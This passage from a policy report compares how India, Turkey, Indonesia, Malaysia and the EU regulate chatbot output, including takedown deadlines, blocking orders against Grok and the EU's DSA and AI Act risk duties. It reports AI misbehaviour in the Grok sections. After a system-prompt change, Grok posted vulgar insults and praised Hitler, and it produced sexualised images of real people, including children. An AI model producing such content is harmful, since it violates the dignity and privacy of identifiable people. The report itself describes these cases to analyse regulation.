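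Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). MeitY replaced it on 15 March. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, suggests that such industry concerns probably prompted the change. Companies no longer needed permission, but they had to tell users that the output of an under-tested model might be unreliable. They also had to identify AI-generated content with labels, metadata or unique identifiers, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*. The ministry sent the new version to eight large social media companies, Business Today reported in *New advisory of MeitY* (2024).

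*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as evidence that the government can adapt quickly. The reversal also left the original dispute largely unresolved, because a warning that Gemini may be wrong does not change what it writes about Modi.

### Whom the 2026 rules cover and what they must label

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) appeared in the gazette on 10 February and took effect ten days later. They define "synthetically generated information" as audio, images or video that are created or altered by computer, appear real, and show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality.

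An October 2025 draft covered artificially generated "information" of any kind. The Takshashila Institution's *Meity's yet another definitional stretch* (2025) criticised this definition as too broad. The final version no longer covers text, and it exempts routine editing, good-faith documents and teaching materials, and changes that only improve accessibility or translation. Forged documents are not exempt.

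The duties depend on what a service does:

| Service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary | Remove unlawful information after an order, and remind users of the rules every three months |
| Intermediary whose tools can create or spread synthetic content | Prevent unlawful synthetic content, and label the rest |
| Large social media platform | Ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check their answers, and label it if so |

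Unlawful synthetic content includes sexual abuse material, forged documents and material on obtaining explosives or weapons. For political subjects, the most important category is content that falsely depicts a person or event in a way likely to deceive. If a user asks an image generator for a photograph of an opposition leader taking a bribe, the provider must have "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to prevent such an image. A crude cartoon of the same scene falls outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates considers satire and re-enactments a grey area because people may disagree about what looks real (*AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, 2026).

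The rules set no acceptable error rate for these measures and do not require tests before launch. A provider can therefore choose its own filter, but it has no set threshold to cite if officials later call the filter inadequate.

Lawful synthetic content needs a prominent visible label or, for audio, an announcement at the start. The draft rules would have required labels to cover at least 10 percent of the content, but the final rules set no size. Where technically feasible, the provider must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make the content, and it must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

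### Whether a chatbot's own answer counts

If Gemini gave the same written answer about Modi today, Google would not have to label it under these rules. The definition of synthetic content covers only audio and visual content, and Nishith Desai Associates report that the ministry's FAQ confirms that pure text falls outside it. But if Gemini produced a realistic video of Modi giving a speech he never gave, the rules would apply even if the user never shared it, because they cover creation as well as publication.

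The rule on removal orders is broader because it concerns unlawful "information", and the amendment merely clarifies that this includes synthetic content. A court or an authorised official could therefore order a company to take down a written answer that a user published through a public link. The rule is harder to apply to an answer that only one person has seen, because officials would have to learn of it first.

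It is also unclear whether a chatbot's provider counts as an intermediary. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that an intermediary receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person. That fits a site that hosts users' posts, but a chatbot writes its own answers. The 2026 rules place duties on intermediaries that offer tools to generate images, which implies that a company offering such tools can be an intermediary. MeitY has also raised intermediaries' reporting duties in a notice to Grok, according to Nishith Desai Associates. Neither the rules nor the notice settles the status of a written answer in a private conversation.

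### Three hours to comply

The amendments shortened most of the deadlines in the IT Rules:

| What starts the deadline | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
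| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The first row matters most for political content, but a politician impersonated in a deepfake could also use the complaint with the two-hour deadline. The October 2025 draft did not include the three-hour limit, according to Telecomlive's *Social media firms must remove 'unlawful, hurtful' content within three hours*, so companies could not comment on it in that consultation.

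Many agencies can send notices, but a police notice must come from an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general. Agencies send them through Sahyog, a government portal launched in 2024. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that agencies used the portal to send platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82 percent of them from state authorities. The total averages nearly 2,000 a day across all platforms.

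Suppose an official sends a chatbot company a notice at 2 a.m. about a shared conversation that accuses a minister of a crime. By 5 a.m., the company must have read the notice, checked the sender's authority to issue it, found the page and disabled access to it. The company therefore needs staff on duty at all hours and software that can block a single page without shutting down the service. It could also add the accusation to its output filter, but an order to remove one page does not clearly require this.

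Large social media platforms must also use automated tools to find content "exactly identical" to what they already removed under an order. Before February they only had to "endeavour" to do so. These tools can find a reposted video, but they would do little about a chatbot that repeats an accusation in different words.

### Loss of protection and the power to block

A company that misses the deadline risks losing its protection under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, rather than facing the escalating warnings and fines it might face in China. According to PSA Legal's *Intermediaries*, this section shields intermediaries from liability for other people's information if they meet their duties under the IT Rules. A protected platform is generally not liable for a defamatory video that a user has posted, but if it loses the protection, it can be sued or prosecuted alongside the user.

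Even after a company loses protection, a claimant or prosecutor still has to show that the content broke a law, so a platform that refuses to remove a lawful post may suffer no penalty. But it would have to judge the post's legality within three hours, and a wrong judgement could leave it liable. Removal carries less risk, because under the 2026 rules a company does not lose its protection by taking content down in compliance with them.

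It is less clear how the sanction applies to accidental mistakes. A large platform fails in its duties if it knowingly permits prohibited or unlabelled synthetic content, but Nishith Desai Associates find no clear threshold for knowledge, and it is unclear to them whether merely failing to detect a deepfake is enough.

Losing Section 79 protection may not be a real threat for a chatbot's own answers, because the section protects companies from liability for third-party information. If a court decided that the provider was the author of an answer, the provider would never have had that protection. It would be directly liable under whatever law the answer broke, however quickly it removed the text.

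A provider must tell users that it may suspend or close their accounts if they create unlawful synthetic content, and that it may disclose their identity to a victim who complains. Neither these rules nor China's 2025 standard sets the number of violations that leads to suspension.

The government can also block content under section 69A of the same act. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) says this power applies only on specified grounds, while notices under section 79 target unlawful content more generally. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015, partly because it required written reasons and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard.

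In June 2026 the government used its blocking power to block all of the messaging service Telegram for six days, affecting 150 million people in India, according to Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*. The Delhi High Court dismissed a challenge on 19 June. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, considers the ruling defensible on the text of the law but criticises the court for not limiting when the government may block an entire platform. On the same reasoning, the government could probably block a chatbot without first ordering its provider to correct particular answers.

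MeitY may also gain a way to make its advisories binding. On 30 March 2026 it proposed requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines to keep their protection from liability. Before the proposal, platforms could contest or delay compliance without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). If this rule had existed in March 2024, a company that ignored the permission clause might have risked losing its protection. In *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*, the Global Network Initiative objected that the ministry can issue these documents without parliamentary approval and that they have no legal authority of their own.

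### Objections and court cases

The government says the amendments are needed because AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, and these can mislead people, invade privacy and threaten "national integrity" (Vikaspedia, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*). Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that officials considered 36 hours too long once something had gone viral. That is a good argument for quickly removing a fake video that appears the night before an election, but a weaker one for quickly removing a written opinion about a politician, which does not deceive anyone about what happened.

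Some industry bodies have asked the ministry to discuss the shorter deadlines. Free-speech advocates worry that platforms will use automated systems that cannot tell satire and political comment from deception. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticizes removals through the online portal for lacking hearings, independent review and public disclosure. Much the same safeguards helped section 69A survive in 2015.

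Meta's figures give the critics some support. Sinha reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies rather than to more government orders, so a much smaller number of decisions may have led to these restrictions. But copy detection may not explain some later blocks. Between 29 September and 23 November, after the period those figures cover, Meta blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations in India that featured the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. It is hard to see why an official would have ordered the removal of an identical greeting or invitation.

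The courts have begun to examine the system, although the cases concern social media posts rather than chatbot answers. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice to Meta about a news network's Facebook page because the officer lacked the required authority. It ordered Meta to restore the page within 24 hours, Mehta (2026) reported in *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders*. The court also read into the IT Rules a duty for authorities to inform the user when they notify the platform, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. A user who receives a copy can challenge the order, though probably not before the three-hour removal deadline.

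Two cases in the Delhi High Court challenge the automated removal of copies. In the first, the legal news site LiveLaw wants Meta to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw (2026) reported that the court issued notice on 19 November, which asks the other side to respond but does not decide the case. Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, filed the second petition on 25 November over the posts featuring Gandhi. Jain claims that Meta's system treats Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords. At a hearing on 3 December, Meta replied that the youth wing should have first used the complaint procedure in the IT Rules, and that the challenge to the law was between Jain and the government. Biswas (2026) reported in *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* that the court will next hear Jain's case on 18 January 2027.

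## Blocking orders against Grok in Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia

Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia have each restricted Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after its failures had become public. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked posts that insulted the president and other protected subjects. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok over sexualised images of real people.

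Users of Musk's social network X can question Grok privately or mention its account in a post to get a public reply. Each public reply is an X post with its own web address, so a court can block it under laws written for ordinary posts. A private answer usually has no web address of its own.

### Turkey's order of July 2025

On 6 July 2025 xAI announced a change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The Turkish news site Bianet reported that the new instructions allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them with argument, and that Grok was to treat mainstream media as potentially biased. Late on 8 July, in reply to users' questions, Grok posted vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad.

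A test before release would have caught this only if xAI had repeated it after changing the instructions. Even China's 2025 standard requires retesting only for "important" updates.

The Ankara chief prosecutor's office applied for a blocking order on its own initiative, and the city's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace approved it early on 9 July. The prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* lists the suspected offences as insulting Atatürk's memory, defaming the president and publicly denigrating religious values.

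Turkey's order covered 50 posts, according to *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a report by İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association that tracks blocking orders. X deleted some of the posts and hid the rest from users in Turkey, but Grok itself stayed available. Among early reports, Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) correctly described a block on some of Grok's content, while Bianet described a nationwide ban on Grok. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025).

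İFÖD lists the order among those under Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law. The article allows blocking to protect life, property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. It provides two routes:

- A judge can order the block directly.
- In urgent cases, the Presidency or a ministry can ask the head of the telecommunications regulator, BTK, to order it. Platforms and internet providers must comply within four hours. BTK must submit the order to a judge within 24 hours, and the judge then has 48 hours to rule.

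Either way, the block should cover only the offending page or section. A judge may block a whole site only if a narrower block is technically impossible or would not stop the violation.

Formally, the July order came close to this procedure, since prosecutors went to a judge first and the block covered specific posts. But as İFÖD describes them, neither route gives the company a warning or a chance to reply beforehand. Uraloğlu said that officials had met X's representatives and asked them to remove some content. He did not say when, so the meeting may have come before or after the court's decision.

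The company said that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Grok had also praised Adolf Hitler that week, and the criticism came from several countries, so the Turkish order was probably only one reason for the change.

### Later Turkish orders

In September 2025 a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, citing national security and public order. X did not carry out the order, which was still unenforced in August 2026. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* notes that the order did not affect the chatbot built into X. Full compliance would have stopped Grok's public replies in Turkey but not its private answers.

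Courts have also continued to block individual posts. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) describes four cases, which do not include the 50 posts of July 2025:

| Date | Grok posts blocked | Subject of the allegations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | A deputy minister's relative who got a civil service job without the required examination |
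| December 2025 | 3 | Stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister |
| March 2026 | 3 | An academic appointment at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University |
| August 2026 | 2 | Fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker from a party allied with the government |

The first case came five months before the July order, although Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) and reports in other outlets described the July order as the first of its kind. The earlier case attracted much less attention, perhaps because it concerned a few posts about a minor official.

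Blocking these posts is much harder to justify than blocking vulgar insults, because they repeated allegations of wrongdoing by people with power. İFÖD links such orders to the Constitutional Court's annulment of Article 9, which protected personal rights. Officials had used that article to get unfavourable reports blocked, and they have since used the national security article instead. In December 2025 an Istanbul court also blocked news reports about the same deputy minister's alleged share dealings, so the courts treated Grok like other publishers of the story.

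Court review has done little to limit blocking under Article 8/A. The Constitutional Court allows such blocks only for content that is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD, which campaigns against these blocks, found that judges had not applied this test in any of the 1,388 decisions it identified from 2020 to 2025. Most decisions repeated the wording of the law without explaining how the content endangered anyone. In a rare exception in December 2025, a judge lifted a five-day-old block on the services marketplace Armut.com because blocking one advertisement would have been enough.

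### Indonesia and Malaysia in January 2026

At the turn of the year, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. X first responded in early January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company also made public image generation a paid feature, which France's ambassador for AI, Clara Chappaz, called a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). Requiring payment may make abusive users easier to identify, but it does not stop the model from making the images.

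Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent formal notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, according to Fortune (2026). TechNode Global (2026) reported that the notices demanded effective technical and moderation safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. X replied on 7 and 9 January. The MCMC complained that the replies relied on users to report harmful content, according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026). The regulator wanted the company to prevent harmful images, but users can report an image only after someone has made it. On 11 January the MCMC restricted access to Grok and said it would keep the restriction until effective safeguards were in place, "in particular to prevent content involving women and children", according to the national news agency, Bernama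 (2026).

Indonesia had acted a day earlier, on 10 January, when its communications ministry, Komdigi, ordered a temporary block on Grok. The minister, Meutya Hafid, said the block was meant to protect "women, children and the larger community". Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital supervision, said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photographs of Indonesian residents, according to Michigan Public (2026). SpaceDaily noted that the Philippines also blocked Grok temporarily.

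Malaysia lifted its restriction after meeting X's representatives. According to The Vibes, X told the regulator, the MCMC, that it had put the necessary safeguards in place, and the MCMC accepted these "initial confirmations" subject to continued monitoring. Euronews' *Indonesia allows Grok back online as Elon Musk vows for service improvements* (2026) shows that access had returned by 2 February.

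Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February, after 22 days, according to Reuters' *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had sent the minister a written commitment. It covered stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). The Indonesian news agency Antara reported that Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

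| | Turkey, July 2025 | Indonesia, 2026 | Malaysia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | Removal request, possibly made later | Initial findings on missing safeguards | Notices on 3 and 8 January, replies on 7 and 9 January |
| Who ordered it | Court, 9 July | Ministry, 10 January | Regulator, 11 January |
| What it covered | 50 posts | Access to Grok | Access to Grok |
| What the company did | Deleted or hid the posts, announced a hate-speech check | Made written commitments | Met the regulator, confirmed safeguards |
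| Restoration | Not needed for the service, which stayed online | 1 February, conditional | By 2 February, with monitoring |

### Suspension as an early step

Under Article 21 of China's Interim Measures, suspension normally follows an order to correct, unless the case is serious. Malaysia's regulator followed a similar sequence but completed it in eight days. It described the restriction as a precaution while "the legislative and regulatory process is still ongoing", so Malaysian users lost access before any final finding against X.

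It is less clear whether Indonesia's ministry gave X a formal deadline before acting. In November 2026, a ministry official said the ministry was preparing a mechanism for giving public notice before it cuts off access, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). That suggests no such mechanism existed in January.

Suspending Grok was probably the first measure that got Indonesia and Malaysia what they asked for. Before the block, X pointed the Malaysian regulator to its reporting tools. Afterwards, X's representatives met the regulator and confirmed specific safeguards, and Indonesia's minister received a letter with commitments that the ministry could check later.

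But X was also under pressure from British and European regulators, who were looking into Grok that month. On 15 January, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) that xAI might already have restricted the tool. Indonesia kept its block for another 17 days. The blocks may therefore have done more to secure promises to particular governments than to cause the technical change.

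Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia announced a measurable condition for restoring access to Grok. X had to offer "effective safeguards", but the regulators did not publish a number of test prompts or an acceptable failure rate, whereas China publishes both for its tests. This let the regulators respond quickly to a new problem, but outsiders cannot tell how well Grok had to perform before it returned.

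### Arguments over blocking

The clearest advantage of blocking orders is speed. The Turkish court ruled within hours of the posts, and Malaysia acted eight days after its first notice. An investigation that ends in a fine can take months, while users keep making images that do lasting harm to the people in them.

A block also gives a state leverage over a company with few staff or assets in the country. Officials can ask local internet providers to cut off the service without first collecting a fine from abroad, which gives the company a reason to negotiate. Malaysia has also been building leverage through licensing. Since 1 January 2026, it has treated messaging and social media services with at least eight million users as registered licensees, whether or not they apply, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC's announcement* (2025). If X meets that threshold, the regulator can also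 regulate it as a licensee.

A narrow order depends heavily on the company's cooperation, as Turkey's case shows. X deleted or hid the 50 posts, so the rest of Grok stayed online. When X declined to hide the whole account, the order had no effect. Bianet doubted that Turkey could technically isolate Grok without affecting X. The authorities could have threatened to block all of X, but doing so would have cut off millions of people to block one account.

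Indonesia and Malaysia chose a broader block, which cut off more lawful uses. People in Jakarta who used Grok to translate letters lost access along with those using it to make fake nude images of classmates. The two governments could not easily have blocked only the image function, because only the company can switch off one feature and leave the others running.

Users can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. The same method would reveal most posts that X hides only in Turkey. A block can still put pressure on a company by keeping away users who won't take this step. It does less to protect the people in the photographs, because a user in a country without a block can still upload a picture of an Indonesian woman, and only a change to Grok itself would protect her from that user.

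Uraloğlu defended intervention by saying that AI is software that acts within the limits people set, and that it was "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request". His argument is a good reason to hold the company responsible for its settings, but it does not determine which answers a state may forbid. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, the lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that barring AI systems from discussing particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. Such a ban could also keep people from finding lawful reporting, because chatbots increasingly compile material that is already public.

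Full Fact supported action against Grok's sexual deepfakes and objected to calling that action censorship, contrasting it with Iran's internet blackout during protests. The distinction is persuasive for these images because they violate the privacy of identifiable people who did not consent, but it does not justify blocking an allegation that a deputy minister's relative skipped an examination.

### Developments to December 2026

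Turkey has since given its officials faster and broader powers. Under Law No. 7590, passed in 2026, a cybersecurity agency that reports to the president can order emergency measures on grounds including national security and public order. Internet companies must comply within two hours, half the time that Article 8/A allows. The agency has 24 hours to submit its decision to a judge, who then has 48 hours to rule. The law does not define the measures, and İFÖD fears they could include filtering or slowing traffic, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey gives presidential cybersecurity agency power to order internet measures*. Such measures might let the agency disrupt Grok without X's cooperation, though they could also disrupt the rest of X.

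On 12 October 2026, 21 rights organisations urged X and other platforms to resist Turkish orders against hundreds of accounts of journalists and activists, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026). The government cited public safety. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports that Turkey had blocked that many by 3 December. İFÖD had counted 995 under Article 8/A in all of 2025. The authorities have also blocked the X account of EngelliWeb, the İFÖD project that publicises blocking orders, according to Webtekno's *EngelliWeb'in de Hesabı Erişime Engellendi*. This makes it harder for people in Turkey to learn of any new order against a chatbot.

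In Indonesia, the digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi had recorded 127 restricted or removed social media items by 8 November, up from 73 two months earlier. They attributed 94 of the items to requests from the communications ministry. The ministry offered to compare its records with theirs, but as of 14 November it had not set a date for introducing the public notice mechanism.

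Several people have sued xAI, arguing that it should be liable for sexual images Grok made of them without their consent. In July 2026, xAI sued a user over child sexual abuse material made with Grok, as Masnick and Bode reported on the technology blog Techdirt.

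## Risk-assessment duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom require certain companies to assess what harm their services could do and to reduce it. Neither jurisdiction has a list of political questions that a chatbot must answer or refuse. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) places this duty on very large platforms and search engines, and the AI Act places it on developers of the most capable models. The UK's Online Safety Act is narrower, because for adults it mainly concerns illegal content.

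None of these laws sets a pass rate for political answers, so a model would not automatically pass or fail based on the share of election questions it answered correctly.

### What the DSA requires companies to assess

Article 34 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the largest services to assess "systemic risks" of four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination
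- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

A company must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. It must consider its algorithms, content moderation and use of data, attempts by outsiders to manipulate the service, and differences between regions and languages.

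Legal content can also put elections at risk. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote, it probably breaks no law, but it could keep people from voting. A Commission explainer reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)* points out that the DSA does not itself define what is illegal. Other EU laws and national laws do, so a statement may be illegal in only some member states.

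Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a provider finds, but mostly leaves the choice of measure to the provider. If a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline, the provider could fine-tune the model, add a link to the electoral authority, or have the chatbot decline such questions. Each would reduce wrong answers, but declining would also keep users from getting correct ones. The provider must give particular consideration to how its measures affect fundamental rights.

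An independent auditor checks compliance every year at the company's expense and gives a positive, qualified or negative opinion. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. In its 2024 election guidelines, the Commission also recommended that companies measure the accuracy of AI answers to questions about elections, but it did not set an acceptable level of accuracy.

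The European Commission can find an assessment inadequate without using a number. It criticised Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements, for not examining tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. The risk had also stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. A chatbot provider that knew its model invented polling dates in smaller EU languages, and reported the same problem every year, could face similar criticism.

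### Which AI services the DSA covers

These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission must first designate the service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so those duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

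Other AI functions come under the DSA because they are part of a designated service. The user numbers below come from the European Commission's July 2026 list and, for ChatGPT, from Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

| Designated service | Monthly EU users | AI function concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 364 million | AI Overviews, the summaries above search results |
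| ChatGPT | 159.1 million, for search | Web search, and possibly ordinary chat |
| Bing | 119 million | AI answers in search |
| X | 115.1 million | Grok, as built into X |

Neither the July list nor the August announcement includes the separate apps of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok.

ChatGPT's legal position is complicated because it searches the web for only some answers. Suppose a user in Brussels asks it whether the 2019 Hong Kong protests were a democracy movement or a riot. The answer clearly falls within the designated service if ChatGPT searches for news articles, but this is less certain if it relies on what the model learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate search from chat. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", which Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess along with the search engine.

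They also think Article 34 allows regulators to look at the model behind the search function, because the model's training data and the way it selects sources affect what users read about politics. OpenAI could hardly assess the search function's effect on elections by checking only the links it displays.

Designation also lets outsiders check the company's claims, because approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites.

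### What the AI Act adds

The DSA applies to a service, whereas the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to the company that develops the model, even if other companies offer it to users. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release.

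A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show its compliance in another way.

The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control over AI.

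The code therefore covers political manipulation, but only when it is large-scale or targets influential people. A developer should test whether its model could help a campaign write deceptive messages tailored to each of two million voters. A single slanted summary of a party's tax policy is unlikely to qualify. A persistent slant across millions of conversations is harder to classify, because it could shift many people's beliefs even if nobody intended it. For each risk, the developer sets the level it considers acceptable and explains its reasons to the Commission's AI Office.

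The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order changes, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

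Amendments passed in 2026 left this part of the act largely intact. They postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems to December 2027, including those for tools intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot does not fall into that category merely because it can discuss politics. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the EU also added a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026. The ban covers the kind of images that led Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok, but not political answers.

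### From an information request to a court order

The Commission enforces the DSA's risk duties itself. Its powers range from asking for information by letter to making a request that can lead a court to cut off the service.

| Measure | When the Commission can use it | Effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | At any time, even before proceedings | Fine of up to 1% of annual turnover for misleading answers, or for ignoring a formal demand |
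| Formal proceedings | It suspects a breach | No penalty yet, but national regulators lose their powers over the matter |
| Interim measures | Users face an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely | Apply for a set period, which it can renew |
| Binding commitments | The company offers them during proceedings | It can reopen the case if the company breaks them |
| Fine | It finds an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
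| Periodic penalty | The company disobeys certain decisions | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Temporary restriction | Other powers have failed and serious harm continues | A national court decides, initially for four weeks |

The Commission does not have to use every measure in this order, but before fining a company it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for a reply. If the breach concerns the risk duties, the company must also produce a plan to correct it, with an independent audit of the results.

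A provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A periodic penalty could add almost €1.4 million a day, more than the highest fine for prohibited content under China's Cybersecurity Law.

Cutting off a service is much harder in the EU than in China or Indonesia. The Commission must invite comments for at least 14 working days, then ask the regulator in the company's home country to act. That regulator first requires the company's management to submit an action plan. If this fails, the regulator can go to court, but only if the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. A chatbot's slanted account of an election would almost never meet that condition.

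The procedure has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricted data access. The Commission took 19 months to fine the online marketplace Temu €200 million and 28 months to fine AliExpress, also an online marketplace, €550 million. None of these fines concerned political content.

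The threat of interim measures can work much faster. On 22 April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose them over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok suspended the disputed functions within two days, and in August the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding.

The closest case on elections also involves TikTok. In December 2024 the Commission ordered the company to keep documents related to Romania's elections and opened formal proceedings 12 days later. As of 24 July 2026, the Commission's list included no fine against TikTok.

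### The European inquiry into Grok

The Commission's dealings with X over Grok began with politics and hate speech. On 19 September 2025 it sent X questions about Grok, including some about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written that summer, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. It later ordered X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026. VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned both the antisemitic content and sexually suggestive images of minors.

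The European Commission then opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026, while Indonesia's block was still in force. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the inquiry covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching the functions concerned. The Commission could therefore find a breach without deciding how many harmful images would have been acceptable.

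The Commission's full announcement mentions the antisemitic posts only as background, and all its examples of illegal content for the new inquiry are sexual images. The inquiry's general wording on illegal content could still cover illegal hate speech.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In her view, X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, its reasoning would strengthen the case that OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's ordinary chat function.

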